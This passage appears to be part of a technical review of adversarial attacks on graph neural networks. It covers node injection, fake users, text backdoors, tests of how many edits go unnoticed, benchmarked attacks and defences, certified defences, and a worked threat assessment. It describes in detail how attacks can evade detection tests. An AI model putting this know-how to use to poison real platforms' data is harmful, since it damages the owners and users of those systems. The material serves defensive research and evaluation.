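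Ma, Ding and Mei tested evasion, so their results don't show what happens when the owner retrains on the altered features. Their experiments also used more information than their attacker is supposed to have. The attacker is supposed to know from experience which features matter, but the benchmark features have no clear meaning, so they used the model's gradients to pick the most important 2%. On Cora, this means adding 1 to, or subtracting 1 from, 28 of the 1,433 word entries, which can produce values that no real text has.

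### Adding new nodes

In many systems, outsiders can't alter existing records but can create new profiles, products or documents. Ma, Trivedi and Koutra designed GraphTextack for these systems. The attack keeps a pool of possible new nodes, each with a set of links and a class from which to draw its text features. It scores each candidate by how much it would change the victim model's confidence in its predictions for nearby nodes and how central it would be in the graph. The attack then combines and varies the best candidates, adds the best result to the graph and repeats the process.

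The main victim model uses a language model to turn each node's text into features. The table gives its accuracy in percent, with budgets as a share of new nodes. WikiCS is a network of Wikipedia articles on computer science, and Products is a sample of the larger graph. The last two columns show a version of Nettack adapted to add nodes and a simple rule based on preferential attachment, the tendency of new nodes to link to well-connected ones. The Nettack version relies on a surrogate model.

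| Graph | No attack | GraphTextack, 1% | GraphTextack, 5% | Nettack, 5% | Simple rule, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.95 | 73.99 | 62.02 | 62.59 | 72.39 |
| PubMed | 71.65 | 60.78 | 42.05 | 45.14 | 50.97 |
| WikiCS | 76.31 | 71.69 | 61.35 | 62.68 | 69.95 |
| OGB-arXiv | 75.44 | 71.95 | 66.61 | 66.76 | 69.27 |
| Products | 83.51 | 78.99 | 69.05 | 70.23 | 75.29 |

GraphTextack lowers accuracy by 9 to 30 points when it adds 5% more nodes, so an owner can't protect a graph just by preventing changes to old records. Node budgets aren't directly comparable with edge budgets, because each new node brings several links. On OGB-arXiv, 5% means about 8,500 new papers. At the reported 47 seconds per injection, generating them would take over four days, and the attacker would still have to get them into the database.

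The queries are the least realistic part of the attack. The attacker needs the victim's confidence scores on a graph that already contains the trial node, so a live platform would have to accept each trial record, recompute its predictions and show the scores to outsiders. Because the attack happens before training, the attacker would presumably have to query an earlier version of the model.

Blocking queries might not help much, however, because the adapted Nettack sends none and comes within 0.2 to 3.1 points of GraphTextack at a 5% budget. Ma, Trivedi and Koutra acknowledge that some applications limit attackers in a different way, by not letting outsiders control both the links and the text of new nodes.

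Some backdoor attacks also leave existing data unchanged. In *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, the attacker can attach a small number of triggers to training nodes but cannot remove or alter anything already in the graph.

### Fake users behind privacy noise

Under local differential privacy, users add random noise to their own data before sending them, so the server never receives the originals. This protects honest users from the server, but it makes fake users harder to recognise.

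In *Devil's Hand*, the attacker knows only the published rules for adding noise and sends no queries. The attacker links each target to one fake user and can also link fake users to each other. The main difficulty is persuading genuine users to accept the links. The attack aims to cause errors on the targets and lower accuracy over the rest of the graph.

*Trust-But-Verify* (He, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) defends against fake users by asking users to rate how much they trust each contact. A fake user would rate its targets highly, while genuine users should give a suspicious contact a low rating. The server compares the ratings each user gives with the ratings they receive, and removes users when the mismatch is large.

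By default, the number of fake users was 1% of the number of nodes. On Cora, GraphSAGE, a GNN, was 69.2% accurate under attack without the defence and 75.7% accurate with it. Across four graphs and two types of GNN, the defence raised accuracy by between 3.9 and 6.5 percentage points. Part of this gain comes from a step that reduces the privacy noise, so the gain overstates the damage from the fake users alone.

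The noise also limits how well such a comparison works. Under the default settings, each empty entry in a user's contact list has a 3.3% chance of becoming a false contact. On Cora, that adds about 88 false contacts to a list with about four real ones. The defence depends on genuine users giving low ratings to someone whose request they accepted, which seems doubtful if the fake profile is convincing.

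### Editing only the text

Luo and colleagues argue that text is often the easiest thing to change. A user can rewrite a profile or post a comment without anyone's help, whereas a new link may need permission or another person's cooperation. Their attack, TAGBD, plants a backdoor by changing the text of a few training nodes so that the trained model assigns a chosen class to any node containing similar trigger text.

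In the TAGBD attack, the attacker reads all the training texts and edges and some of the labels, and trains a surrogate model. One version of the attack replaces a node's text, and the other adds text to the end of it. With about 27 altered papers on Cora, the model assigned the attacker's chosen class to 100% of the test nodes that carried a trigger under the first version and 99.6% under the second. On OGB-arXiv, the rates were 99.5% and 96.5%.

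These rates don't measure overall accuracy, which a backdoor is meant to leave intact. Luo and colleagues report that accuracy stayed intact, but on Cora the poisoned models scored 86.7% on ordinary nodes and the unpoisoned one only 77.8%. Poisoning is unlikely to improve a model by nine points, so the models were probably not trained in the same way.

TAGBD requires an attacker to edit the text of each poisoned node and give it the target label. On a platform where moderators assign the labels, a user who can edit only a profile could not change the label. The attacker must also be able to put a trigger into the text of every node that the attacker wants the model to misclassify later.

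The text is also sometimes conspicuous. In one published example, the replacement for a paper's abstract repeats a phrase about eliminating algorithms over and over. A human reader would notice the repetition even if an automatic filter missed it.

### How many edits go unnoticed

Attackers who can edit a graph may still need to hide their edits. Zügner and colleagues made an early attempt to define a hidden attack. Their method, Nettack, accepts only edits that barely change the distribution of node degrees. It fits a curve to the degrees before and after the attack and compares the two. The limit is so strict that two samples from the same distribution would fail it 95% of the time.

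Hussain and colleagues use a looser two-part test, which compares the degrees in the clean and edited graphs and then the local clustering coefficients. A node's local clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other. If a node has three neighbours that are all linked to one another, its coefficient is 1. Linking it to a fourth node that has no links to those neighbours adds three unlinked pairs, and the coefficient drops to 0.5.

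For each part they use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They call an attack unnoticeable if neither gap is statistically significant at the 5% level. The table shows the largest share of edges that each attack could change without failing:

| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | Polblogs | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structack, degree or PageRank | 1% | 0.75% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
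| Structack, betweenness and Katz | 1% | 1% | 0.75% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Metattack | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.4% | did not finish |
| Random edges | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| DICE | 7.5% | 5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| MinMax | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 5% | 0.4% |
| PGD | 10% | 7.5% | 5% | 10% | 0.4% |

Hussain and colleagues tried 13 budgets between 0.1% and 20%, so each true limit lies between the reported value and the next budget up. On Cora, Structack passes with 38 to 50 edits, Metattack with 50 and PGD with 380.

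Structack does badly because it changes many nodes in the same way. With $k$ edits, it gives $2k$ of the least connected nodes one extra edge each. If they all had a single edge before, the share of nodes with one edge falls by $2k/n$. For two graphs of $n$ nodes, the test reports a significant difference once the gap exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$, so Structack goes unnoticed only while

$$\frac{2k}{n} \le 1.36\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad k \le 0.96\sqrt{n}$$

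On Cora this allows 47 edits, between the 38 in a 0.75% budget and the 50 in a 1% budget. The same formula gives the correct limit for the degree and PageRank versions on all five graphs, so the degree comparison alone seems to explain why Structack fails. The clustering comparison probably adds little, since a node with one neighbour has no pairs of neighbours whose links could change.

Percentage budgets are misleading on large graphs because, under the formula, the number of edits that can stay hidden grows only with the square root of the number of nodes. On OGB-arXiv it would be about 395, or 0.03% of the edges. Other attacks can also hide a smaller percentage of edits on the largest graph in the table, where PGD stays hidden only up to 0.4%.

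### What this does to the 5% comparison

At the standard 5% budget, Structack and Metattack fail the test on every graph with a result. DICE, MinMax and PGD pass on the three smaller citation graphs, but no attack passes on PubMed. Comparing accuracy at 5% therefore mixes attacks that this test would detect with attacks it would miss.

The ranking could be very different if every attack had to stay hidden. On Polblogs, Structack did more damage at 5% than any informed attack, but it passes the test there only up to 0.2%. If its damage shrinks in proportion, it would lower the GCN's accuracy by about 0.8 points at that level. PGD lowered it by 11.4 points at 5% and still passed. On Cora, the same estimate for Structack at 0.75% is also about 0.8 points, or 15 of the 1,988 test papers. These estimates are rough, because Hussain and colleagues measured damage only at 5% and the first edits may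 do more harm than later ones.

An attack that passes this test can still be detectable by another. *Disttack* compares how similar nodes are to their neighbours before and after an attack, and finds a clear shift under Metattack and SGA. PGD might also fail that kind of check, even where the graph's degrees and clustering look normal.

*On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) finds that four such measures, including the two that Hussain and colleagues use, hardly change until an attack has altered the graph severely. Structack is easier to notice than these measures suggest because its edits all fall on the same kind of node. The study also shows that an attacker who knows the measure can choose edits that keep its value low, so a graph's owner gains little from relying on a single published test.

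### When there is no clean copy

All of these tests compare the edited graph with a clean one, which the owner may not have. If the attack began before the owner first collected the data, even the earliest copy is poisoned. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* describes the same problem for private graph statistics, where a server without trusted earlier data cannot directly check how many edits an attacker made.

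Real graphs also change without being attacked. Cora fails the degree test once about 96 papers with one citation gain a second. A busy network could change that much in a few weeks of ordinary growth, and an owner who investigated every failure would mostly find legitimate activity. Hussain and colleagues accept this objection and suggest comparing the graph with a model of its normal growth, or using data that record when each edge appeared.

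Dated records would let an owner check whether this month's new edges look like those of earlier months. The comparison would not be conclusive, because attackers can change too. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Dynamic Graphs* (2026) considers an attacker who buys accounts cheaply, loses some to suspensions and carries on with others. An owner who compares each month only with the one before could also miss a slow attack. On Cora, 38 edits a month would pass the degree test every time but exceed the 5% budget within seven months, so the owner also needs to compare against an older copy.

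## Whether the damage survives realistic victims

Most of the damage figures so far come from an ordinary GCN, often with settings the experimenters fixed in advance. A real owner would tune the model, and might also choose another architecture or add a defence. Ngo and colleagues built their May 2026 benchmark to measure how much these choices change the results of targeted attacks.

### How the benchmark works

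The benchmark tests six published attacks (FGA, GOttack, Nettack, PGD, PR-BCD and SGA) and its own simple baseline, L¹D-RND. The published attacks are informed and rely on a surrogate, because the attacker does not know which model the owner uses. Four of the victims are undefended GNNs that differ in how they combine a node's neighbours: GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN and PNA. Nine more have defences.

For each of the smaller graphs, the procedure is:

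1. Split the nodes at random into 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. Do this five times.
2. For each split, try every combination of settings for the victim and keep the one with the best validation accuracy. For the GCN there are 2,187 combinations.
3. Train the victim and pick 50 test nodes that it classifies correctly: the ten with the most edges, the ten with the fewest, the ten it is most sure of, the ten it is least sure of and ten at random.
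4. Attack each target separately with one to five edits. Check whether the trained victim now gets the target wrong (evasion), and whether a victim retrained on the edited graph does (poisoning).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 three times per split.

The experiments took 453,461 training runs, including 354,501 for tuning. All tuning used the clean graph, even for the poisoning tests. The results therefore apply to an owner who chose the settings before the attack and kept them when retraining. An owner who had collected poisoned data from the start would have to tune on those data too.

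The table shows the percentage of targets that a poisoned GCN misclassified, with one and five edits per target:

| Attack | Cora, 1 | Cora, 5 | Citeseer, 1 | Citeseer, 5 | PubMed, 1 | PubMed, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 15.5 | 34.7 | 16.3 | 42.9 | 9.7 | 23.2 |
| FGA | 30.0 | 65.1 | 31.9 | 63.7 | 35.3 | 58.0 |
| Nettack | 33.5 | 63.1 | 36.4 | 63.3 | 34.1 | 58.4 |
| PGD | 31.7 | 58.5 | 30.8 | 57.7 | 33.6 | 45.5 |
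| PR-BCD | 32.8 | 63.7 | 34.3 | 63.7 | 29.6 | 54.4 |
| SGA | 29.3 | 63.7 | 25.2 | 60.3 | 34.1 | 54.4 |
| GOttack | 33.3 | 63.2 | 34.3 | 62.0 | 35.6 | 59.2 |

The six informed attacks do similar damage. With one edit on Cora, the best and worst differ by about four points, roughly the spread between runs of a single attack. The choice of victim model matters somewhat more. Averaged over the three graphs and all five budgets, Nettack made GraphSAGE misclassify 48% of the targets, compared with 53% to 57% for the other three undefended models.

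### A baseline that flips a coin

For each edit, L¹D-RND flips a coin to decide whether to add or remove an edge at the target.

- To add an edge, it draws a random sample of nodes that are not yet neighbours and links the target to the one with the highest degree.
- To remove an edge, it draws a random sample of the target's original neighbours and cuts the link to the one with the highest influence score. The score adds up the absolute feature values of that neighbour and of every node connected to it.

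On Cora, where each feature is 0 or 1, the influence score is a count of the words in the neighbour's paper and the papers around it. A neighbour with many links therefore tends to score highly, so the removal step also depends largely on degree.

L¹D-RND is a label-free attack. A version that only adds edges uses just the node degrees, so it is structure-only. In evasion tests with five edits, this version consistently beat random edits and sometimes the full L¹D-RND.

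The preference for hubs is the opposite of what Structack recommends, which probably helps explain why L¹D-RND does the least damage to the GCN in the table above. But against PNA, which combines several summaries of a node's neighbours, L¹D-RND was the strongest of the seven attacks on all three citation graphs in evasion with one edit.

L¹D-RND ranks last across all undefended models on the three homophilous graphs. Against three defended models, each tested on three graphs at five budgets, it had the highest success rate in 18 of 45 poisoning settings and 19 of 45 evasion settings. Many of these wins probably come from one defence, GRAND, which trains on randomly altered copies of the graph and pushes the model towards consistent predictions. L¹D-RND was the best attack in 26 of GRAND's 30 settings. With two edits per target on Cora, it made GRAND misclassify 63% of the targets in evasion,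 compared with 30% for Nettack and at most 22% for the other five attacks. An owner who tested GRAND only with gradient attacks would greatly overestimate its safety.

### Which defences hold

The table compares GNNGuard, which weakens or removes edges between dissimilar nodes, with the other defences when poisoning attacks make one edit per target. Each figure is the percentage of targets misclassified, averaged over the seven attacks. The first row gives the same average for an undefended GCN, calculated from the benchmark's results.

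| Victim | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 29.4 | 29.9 | 30.3 | 41.6 | 43.8 |
| GNNGuard | 8.2 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| RUNG | 18.8 | 19.0 | – | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| GARNET | 20.5 | 21.5 | 16.5 | 21.9 | 26.1 |
| GRAND | 20.8 | 23.5 | 20.6 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| GCORN | 22.7 | 20.0 | – | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 24.0 | 26.7 | 29.0 | – | – |
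| ElasticGNN | 25.7 | 27.3 | 21.2 | 25.1 | 22.9 |
| NoisyGNN | 26.1 | 29.5 | 16.0 | 61.8 | 49.8 |
| RobustGCN | 30.2 | 27.2 | 31.2 | 33.7 | 31.6 |

On the three citation graphs, GNNGuard cuts the attack success rate by at least 70%. Most other defences help much less, and RobustGCN is hardly better than no defence. GNNGuard becomes less effective as the attacker is allowed more edits. With five edits per target on Cora, Nettack still succeeds against it 28% of the time.

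GNNGuard also removes much of the advantage of extra information. With one edit on Cora, Nettack beats L¹D-RND by 18 points against the GCN but by only half a point against GNNGuard. On PubMed, L¹D-RND is the strongest of the seven attacks on GNNGuard. Informed attacks probably choose neighbours very unlike the target, and GNNGuard discards such edges. With five edits on Cora, Nettack leads L¹D-RND by nine points against GNNGuard, so labels and a surrogate still help an attacker who can make more changes.

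GNNGuard scored zero on Chameleon because it removed every edge of the graph, so false edges could not affect its predictions. It removed them because connected nodes in Chameleon are rarely similar. The benchmark counts only correct predictions that an attack makes wrong, so a model can get a perfect score even if it discards all the information in the graph's edges.

### Heterophilic graphs reverse the ranking

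Nettack is the strongest attack overall on the homophilous graphs but nearly useless on the heterophilic ones. These are the poisoning results for an undefended GCN, again in percent of targets:

| Attack | Squirrel, 1 edit | Squirrel, 5 edits | Chameleon, 1 edit | Chameleon, 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 70.3 | 74.3 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| FGA | 63.9 | 72.4 | 66.4 | 63.1 |
| L¹D-RND | 34.7 | 71.5 | 35.6 | 68.1 |
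| GOttack | 13.6 | 13.6 | 27.1 | 24.7 |
| Nettack | 2.8 | 2.3 | 7.9 | 8.4 |

With five edits, L¹D-RND, an attack that reads no labels, does almost as well as the best-informed attack on Squirrel and better than FGA on Chameleon. With one edit, it is much less reliable, and its success rate has a standard deviation of more than 20 percentage points across runs.

Averaged over attacks and undefended models, a single edit succeeds more often on heterophilic graphs than on homophilous ones (34% against 28%), but five edits succeed less often (47% against 52%). The first false edge may do more harm where the neighbours' labels already differ, and later edges may add less because there is less useful signal left to corrupt.

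Ngo and colleagues describe RUNG as reducing the success rate of most attacks on these graphs to about 2%. That is true of evasion, but poisoning succeeds 12% to 14% of the time even with a single edit. They also misread some of their own figures in the benchmark's appendix. Evasion attacks on GRAND succeed less often on heterophilic graphs (3.3%) than on homophilous ones (19.1%), but they take this drop as a sign that GRAND deteriorates.

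### A larger graph

On OGB-arXiv, the benchmark used one split, two undefended victims and the three attacks that finished in time. The poisoning results are:

| Attack | GCN, 1 edit | GCN, 5 edits | GraphSAGE, 1 edit | GraphSAGE, 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 36.7 | 58.7 | 40.0 | 74.7 |
| PR-BCD | 22.0 | 39.3 | 17.3 | 26.0 |
| L¹D-RND | 17.3 | 38.7 | 17.3 | 34.7 |

A graph's large size therefore does not by itself weaken attacks on single nodes. SGA does about as well here as on the small citation graphs. It does best here against GraphSAGE, the most resistant undefended model on those smaller graphs, so an owner cannot assume that an architecture's robustness on Cora carries over to other graphs. L¹D-RND roughly matches PR-BCD on the GCN with five edits and does better on GraphSAGE, even though PR-BCD also uses labels and a surrogate.

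### Choosing other targets and tuning the victim

Earlier evaluations mostly followed Nettack's choice of 40 targets: ten that the model classifies with high confidence, ten that it classifies with low confidence and 20 at random. Few of these targets have many edges, because well-connected nodes are rare in small citation graphs. The benchmark's well-connected targets were much harder to attack. On the three homophilous graphs, the seven attacks had success rates between 0.05 and 0.28 on these nodes, even without a defence.

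The next table shows how often the three strongest attacks succeeded in evasion at different degrees, averaged over the four undefended models:

| Degree of the target | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 8 | 50% | 26% |
| 12 | 47% | 19% |
| 15 | 18% | 1% |

This is consistent with Structack, which selects low-degree nodes. But well-connected nodes resisted partly because the test gave every target the same number of edits, from one to five, whereas Bojchevski and Günnemann let their attacker make three more edits than the target had edges. Nodes with many edges therefore take more edits to attack, but the benchmark does not show that they are safe from an attacker who can make more.

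Choosing targets by degree lowered the measured success rates by 9.8 percentage points on average, and by 15 on PubMed. For PR-BCD with three edits on PubMed, the difference was about 26 points. Published success rates are therefore of little use for judging the risk to an account with hundreds of contacts, though they are a better guide for new accounts, which have few.

Tuning, by contrast, moved success rates in both directions, by up to 16 points one way and 19 the other. The average change was 5.2 points, which is larger than the gap on Cora between the best-informed and worst-informed attacks with one edit. Tuned victims were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, while on PubMed tuning sometimes made GraphSAGE more robust. Choosing the settings with the best accuracy on clean data evidently does not select for robustness.

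### Features from language models

The benchmark's victims use standard features, such as word counts. Owners of text data can now use language models to produce richer ones. In March 2026, Ma and colleagues tested how victims with these richer features respond to poisoning. They combined eight ways of producing features with a GCN, a GAT and GraphSAGE, which gave 24 victims. They used nine attacks: three targeted attacks on edges, three global attacks on edges and three attacks on the text.

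The four datasets were Cora, PubMed, a sample of about 12,000 Amazon products and a sample of about 13,000 computer science papers. The papers in the last sample all date from 2023 or later, so most of the language models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

In the strongest Nettack test, the attacker made five edits per target, and the targets had more than ten edges each. The table shows a GCN's percentage accuracy on these targets for each graph, with ordinary features and with the language-model features that did best under attack. The clean figures were calculated from the relative drops in accuracy that Ma and colleagues report.

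| Graph | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Language model, clean | Language model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.5 | 58.15 | 85.1 | 67.56 |
| PubMed | 89.5 | 70.93 | 90.3 | 84.76 |
| Amazon products | 84.7 | 75.12 | 88.8 | 85.84 |
| Recent papers | 68.5 | 56.39 | 77.8 | 67.49 |

On PubMed, both versions start at about 90% accuracy, but the attack lowers the ordinary version's accuracy by 19 points and the language-model version's by less than six, so most of the difference under attack comes from greater robustness. On the recent papers, the two versions lose similar amounts (12 and 10 points), and the language-model version ends up ahead mainly because it was more accurate to begin with.

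The best features on PubMed come from TAPE, which prompts GPT-3.5 to predict a paper's class and explain the prediction, then encodes the output with a smaller language model. Among the papers whose TAPE features are most similar to a given paper's, 92% share its class, compared with 76% for ordinary features. A GNN with such features relies less on the edges, so false edges do less harm.

An owner could not know in advance which features would work best, and some did not help. On Cora, a GAT with features from one of OpenAI's embedding models scored 52.1% under Nettack, less than the 54.0% it scored with ordinary features. Changing the architecture can also prevent much of the damage. With ordinary features on PubMed, GraphSAGE scored 81.7% under Nettack, compared with 70.9% for the GCN. Ma and colleagues suggest that GraphSAGE resists the attack better because it keeps a node's own representation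 separate from those of its neighbours.

Ma and colleagues gave the attacker the full graph and all the texts to make the attacks strong, and they note that attackers who know less usually do less damage. But the attacks still had a weakness, because each produced one edited graph for all the victims to train on and did not adapt its edits to the language-model features. The global attacks also look weak compared with other measurements. When Metattack changed 20% of PubMed's edges, the GCN lost 12 points, while Wu and colleagues measured a loss of 23 points at half that budget.

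Attacks on the text alone did little. The most damaging one, which rewrote whole sentences, lowered the performance of a GCN with ordinary features by at most 4.6 points. Combined with Metattack, however, it harmed some language-model victims more than ordinary ones, so an attacker has more reason to change the text when the victim relies more on it. On PubMed, adding the rewriting to Metattack lowered the performance of a GCN with features from the embedding model E5-Large by another 7.6 points, compared with 0.7 for ordinary features.

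Ma and colleagues also propose a defence that deletes every edge whose two ends have dissimilar language-model features. In the Metattack test on PubMed, this defence raised the accuracy of a GCN with TAPE features from 84.9% to 94.2%, slightly above the model's 93.1% on the clean graph, but it made no real difference on Cora.

### Attackers who know the defence

Both GNNGuard and this filter were tested against attacks that were not designed to get around them. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues objected in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022) that a defence can look strong until somebody designs an attack against it. According to Ngo and colleagues, the paper warns that graph learning researchers have yet to learn from computer vision, where researchers published many unreliable evaluations because they neglected such adaptive attacks.

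An attacker might adapt to a similarity filter by linking a genetics paper to a neuroscience paper with much the same vocabulary, rather than to the most dissimilar paper available. The filter would let this edge through, but it would still help the defender, because a neighbour with similar features changes the target's representation less, and the attacker has fewer candidates to choose from.

The benchmark partly addresses this objection. Ngo and colleagues also ran PR-BCD adaptively, computing its edits directly on the defended model instead of on a surrogate, and found only marginal differences. This is evidence that not every defence collapses once the attacker has access to it. But they tested only one general-purpose attack this way, and explicitly left out attacks built to circumvent a particular defence's core mechanism. GRAND's failure against a coin-flipping baseline also supports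 the objection, because finding an attack that the usual tests had missed required no knowledge of GRAND. MetaDist also damaged three defended models with edits computed on an ordinary GCN.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate avoids this contest by proving that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, obtain such proofs by splitting the data and taking a vote:

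1. Assign every edge to one of $k$ parts, using a fixed function of the features of its two nodes.
2. Train a separate GNN on each part.
3. Classify each node by a majority vote of the $k$ models.

Adding or deleting an edge affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. If $n_c$ models vote for the winning class $c$, the prediction is safe against

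$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}_{c' < c}\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

edits, where $\mathbf{1}_{c' < c}$ is 1 for a rival class that would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Suppose 600 of 800 models vote for genetics, 150 for neuroscience and 50 for other topics, and genetics wins ties with neuroscience. Then $r$ is 225. After 225 edits the vote could at worst be 375 to 375, and the answer would still be genetics.

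The proof holds however the attacker chooses the edits, whether they know only the graph's structure or also every label, every model's weights and the function that assigns the edges. It requires the features to be genuine, because they determine where each edge goes, and it does not cover attackers who add new nodes.

The same method protects against false labels if the owner splits the labels instead of the edges. Splitting both gives a guarantee against any mixture of false labels and edge changes.

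### How large the certified budgets are

With $k$ parts, even a unanimous vote tolerates at most $k/2$ changes, so a large guarantee needs many parts, but graphs have little data to divide. With 800 parts, Cora-ML has about ten edges per part. Dividing the labels into 80 parts leaves about ten per part to cover seven classes, and simply splitting the labels reduces accuracy to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single GCN.

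Gosch and colleagues therefore let each model fill in its own part. For labels, the method spreads the known ones along the edges, then trains a GNN and adds its most confident guesses. For edges, it trains a GNN on the few that are available and links nodes that the GNN confidently places in the same class. None of this uses information from other parts, so one poisoned edge still affects only one vote. The table shows the limits for the main experiments:

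| Type of change | Graph | Parts | Most changes any prediction can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Cora-ML | 80 | 40 |
| Labels | PubMed | 500 | 250 |
| Edges | Cora-ML and PubMed | 800 | 400 |

On Cora-ML, 400 edges is just above the 5% budget of 399 that many attack papers use. On PubMed, it is less than 1% of the edges. These are upper limits, and a smaller share of nodes has a guarantee as the number of changes approaches them. In a two-class version of Cora-ML, for example, 66.5% of test nodes had predictions that were both correct and guaranteed when the attacker could change 5% of the labels, and 36.2% did when the attacker could change 10%.

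A classifier that uses only features is immune to any number of false edges, and in these experiments its accuracy was 68% to 74%, depending on the graph. Gosch and colleagues therefore count only certified accuracy above that level as useful. Their voting models reached about 76% on unaltered data in a comparison of three GNN types, so the guaranteed benefit of using the graph can be small. On Citeseer, an ordinary GCN was less accurate (67.5%) than the classifier without edges (70.4%) even without an attack.

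The method also depends on homophily. In tests on artificial graphs, it began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class and worked well when more than 70% did. The combined guarantee for labels and edges is of little use on the smaller graphs, where the data can be split into only about ten parts and even one change removes most of the certified accuracy.

Computing time also limits the edge certificate. When the number of added edges equals the number in the original graph, training took 1.9 seconds per part on Cora-ML and 67.8 seconds on OGB-arXiv. For 800 parts, that is about 25 minutes on Cora-ML and 15 hours on OGB-arXiv, and useful guarantees usually need many more added edges. Gosch and colleagues conclude that the edge certificate does not scale to OGB-arXiv, although the label certificate does.

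The real protection may be better than the guaranteed minimum. Gosch and colleagues computed poisoning edits on a single GCN and applied them to the 800-part ensemble, whose accuracy hardly changed. They did not adapt the attack to the voting scheme and regard doing so as an open problem. A successful adaptation could lower the measured accuracy towards the certified level but not below it.

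## A worked threat assessment

Published damage figures vary so much between graphs, victims and laboratories that owners have to measure the risk on their own data. The work goes in this order:

1. List the plausible attackers, with the data each can see, the edits each can make and whether each needs to stay hidden.
2. Choose a test attack for every level of information on the list, and add random edits.
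3. Fix one budget, one victim model and one set of data splits for all the attacks.
4. For each attack, record the accuracy lost, the running time, the memory and the largest budget that would go unnoticed. Record failed runs too.
5. Repeat the tests with a defence.
6. Report the results separately for each attacker.

The shared splits in step 3 matter because a GCN's clean accuracy on Cora varies by about ±1.1 points. An attack tested on easier splits could look a point weaker than it is. The victim should also be the tuned model that the owner would use.

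Using a single budget makes the attacks comparable, but that budget may be too large for an attacker who has to stay hidden. Metattack picks one edge at a time, so a run with 253 edits on Cora also produces the poisoned graph for every smaller budget. To test smaller budgets, the owner only has to save those graphs during the run and train a victim model on each. PGD needs a new run for every budget.

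The owner should also train a classifier that ignores the edges. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) uses such a model to decide when to stop increasing the attack budget. Once the attacked GNN does worse than the classifier, the owner would be better off using the classifier instead, so damage from larger budgets no longer matters.

### The attackers

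Suppose a library uses a GCN to sort papers by topic, and Cora is its citation database. It might list these attackers:

| Attacker | Data and access | Test attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rival with the citation list | edges | Structack |
| Rival who has also collected the texts | edges and features | BBGA or CLGA |
| Contributor who labelled the training papers | edges, features and 10% of the labels | Metattack |
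| Employee who maintains the model | the same, plus the model's parameters | PGD |

Hussain and colleagues published figures for three of these four attackers in 2021, all with a 5% budget against an undefended GCN. They did not test a label-free attack, but the rival who has the texts could do at least as much damage as Structack.

A library running its own tests should also limit each attack to the pairs of papers that the attacker could actually connect. That might leave very few pairs for the two rivals, who would first need to get into the database.

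### Strength against time on Cora

On a plot of the GCN's accuracy against the attack's running time, the best attacks are those with low values on both axes. An attack drops out if another is both faster and more damaging. Four of the 11 timed attacks remain:

| Attack | Minutes | Accuracy (%) | Extra points lost per extra minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structack, degree and communities | 0.05 | 78.51 | – |
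| Structack, PageRank and Katz | 1.32 | 78.40 | 0.09 |
| Metattack | 7.65 | 76.83 | 0.25 |
| PGD | 12.08 | 75.15 | 0.38 |

DICE can be ruled out because the first attack in the table was faster and did more damage. DICE took 0.07 minutes and left the GCN with 80.09% accuracy. MinMax was slower than PGD and did less damage.

The fastest version of Structack lowers accuracy by 4.93 points in three seconds. Random edges, which need almost no computing, lower it by 2.88 points, so Structack adds about two points of damage. Switching to PageRank and Katz similarity lowers accuracy by another 0.11 points, or two test papers. That difference is well within the ±0.5 spread between runs, so the library can ignore the PageRank and Katz version.

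The return on each further minute then rises. Going from the fastest Structack to PGD gains an average of 0.28 points per minute, while stopping at Metattack gains only 0.22. An attacker who could run all three and valued every minute equally would therefore never choose Metattack. They would choose Structack if a minute were worth more than 0.28 points to them, and PGD if it were worth less.

Time hardly matters at this scale, though, because PGD's extra 12 minutes cost 20 cents at the rental price of $1 an hour assumed earlier. The attacker's main constraint on Cora is access to the labels and the model.

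### Matching the attacks to the attackers

The next step is to remove the attacks that each attacker lacks the information to run. The table shows what remains, with random edits for comparison:

| Attacker | Attack | Points lost | Extra errors in 1,988 test papers | Memory | Largest hidden budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | random edges | 2.88 | 57 | not reported | 2.5% |
| Rival with the citation list | Structack, degree and communities | 4.93 | 98 | 322 MB | 0.75% |
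| Contributor | Metattack | 6.61 | 131 | 2,096 MB | 1% |
| Employee | PGD | 8.29 | 165 | 2,232 MB | 7.5% |

If the library compares the graph's node degrees and clustering with those of a clean copy, only the employee's attack goes undetected at a 5% budget.

Ruling out one attack can also make another worth considering again. Suppose an employee has every label but no access to the model and needs to stay hidden. Structack and Metattack fail the visibility test at 5%, but DICE passes and lowers accuracy by 3.35 points. DICE had dropped out of the comparison only because Structack beat it, and this employee can't use Structack without being noticed. The owner should therefore repeat the comparison of strength and time for each attacker, using only the attacks that fit that attacker's constraints.

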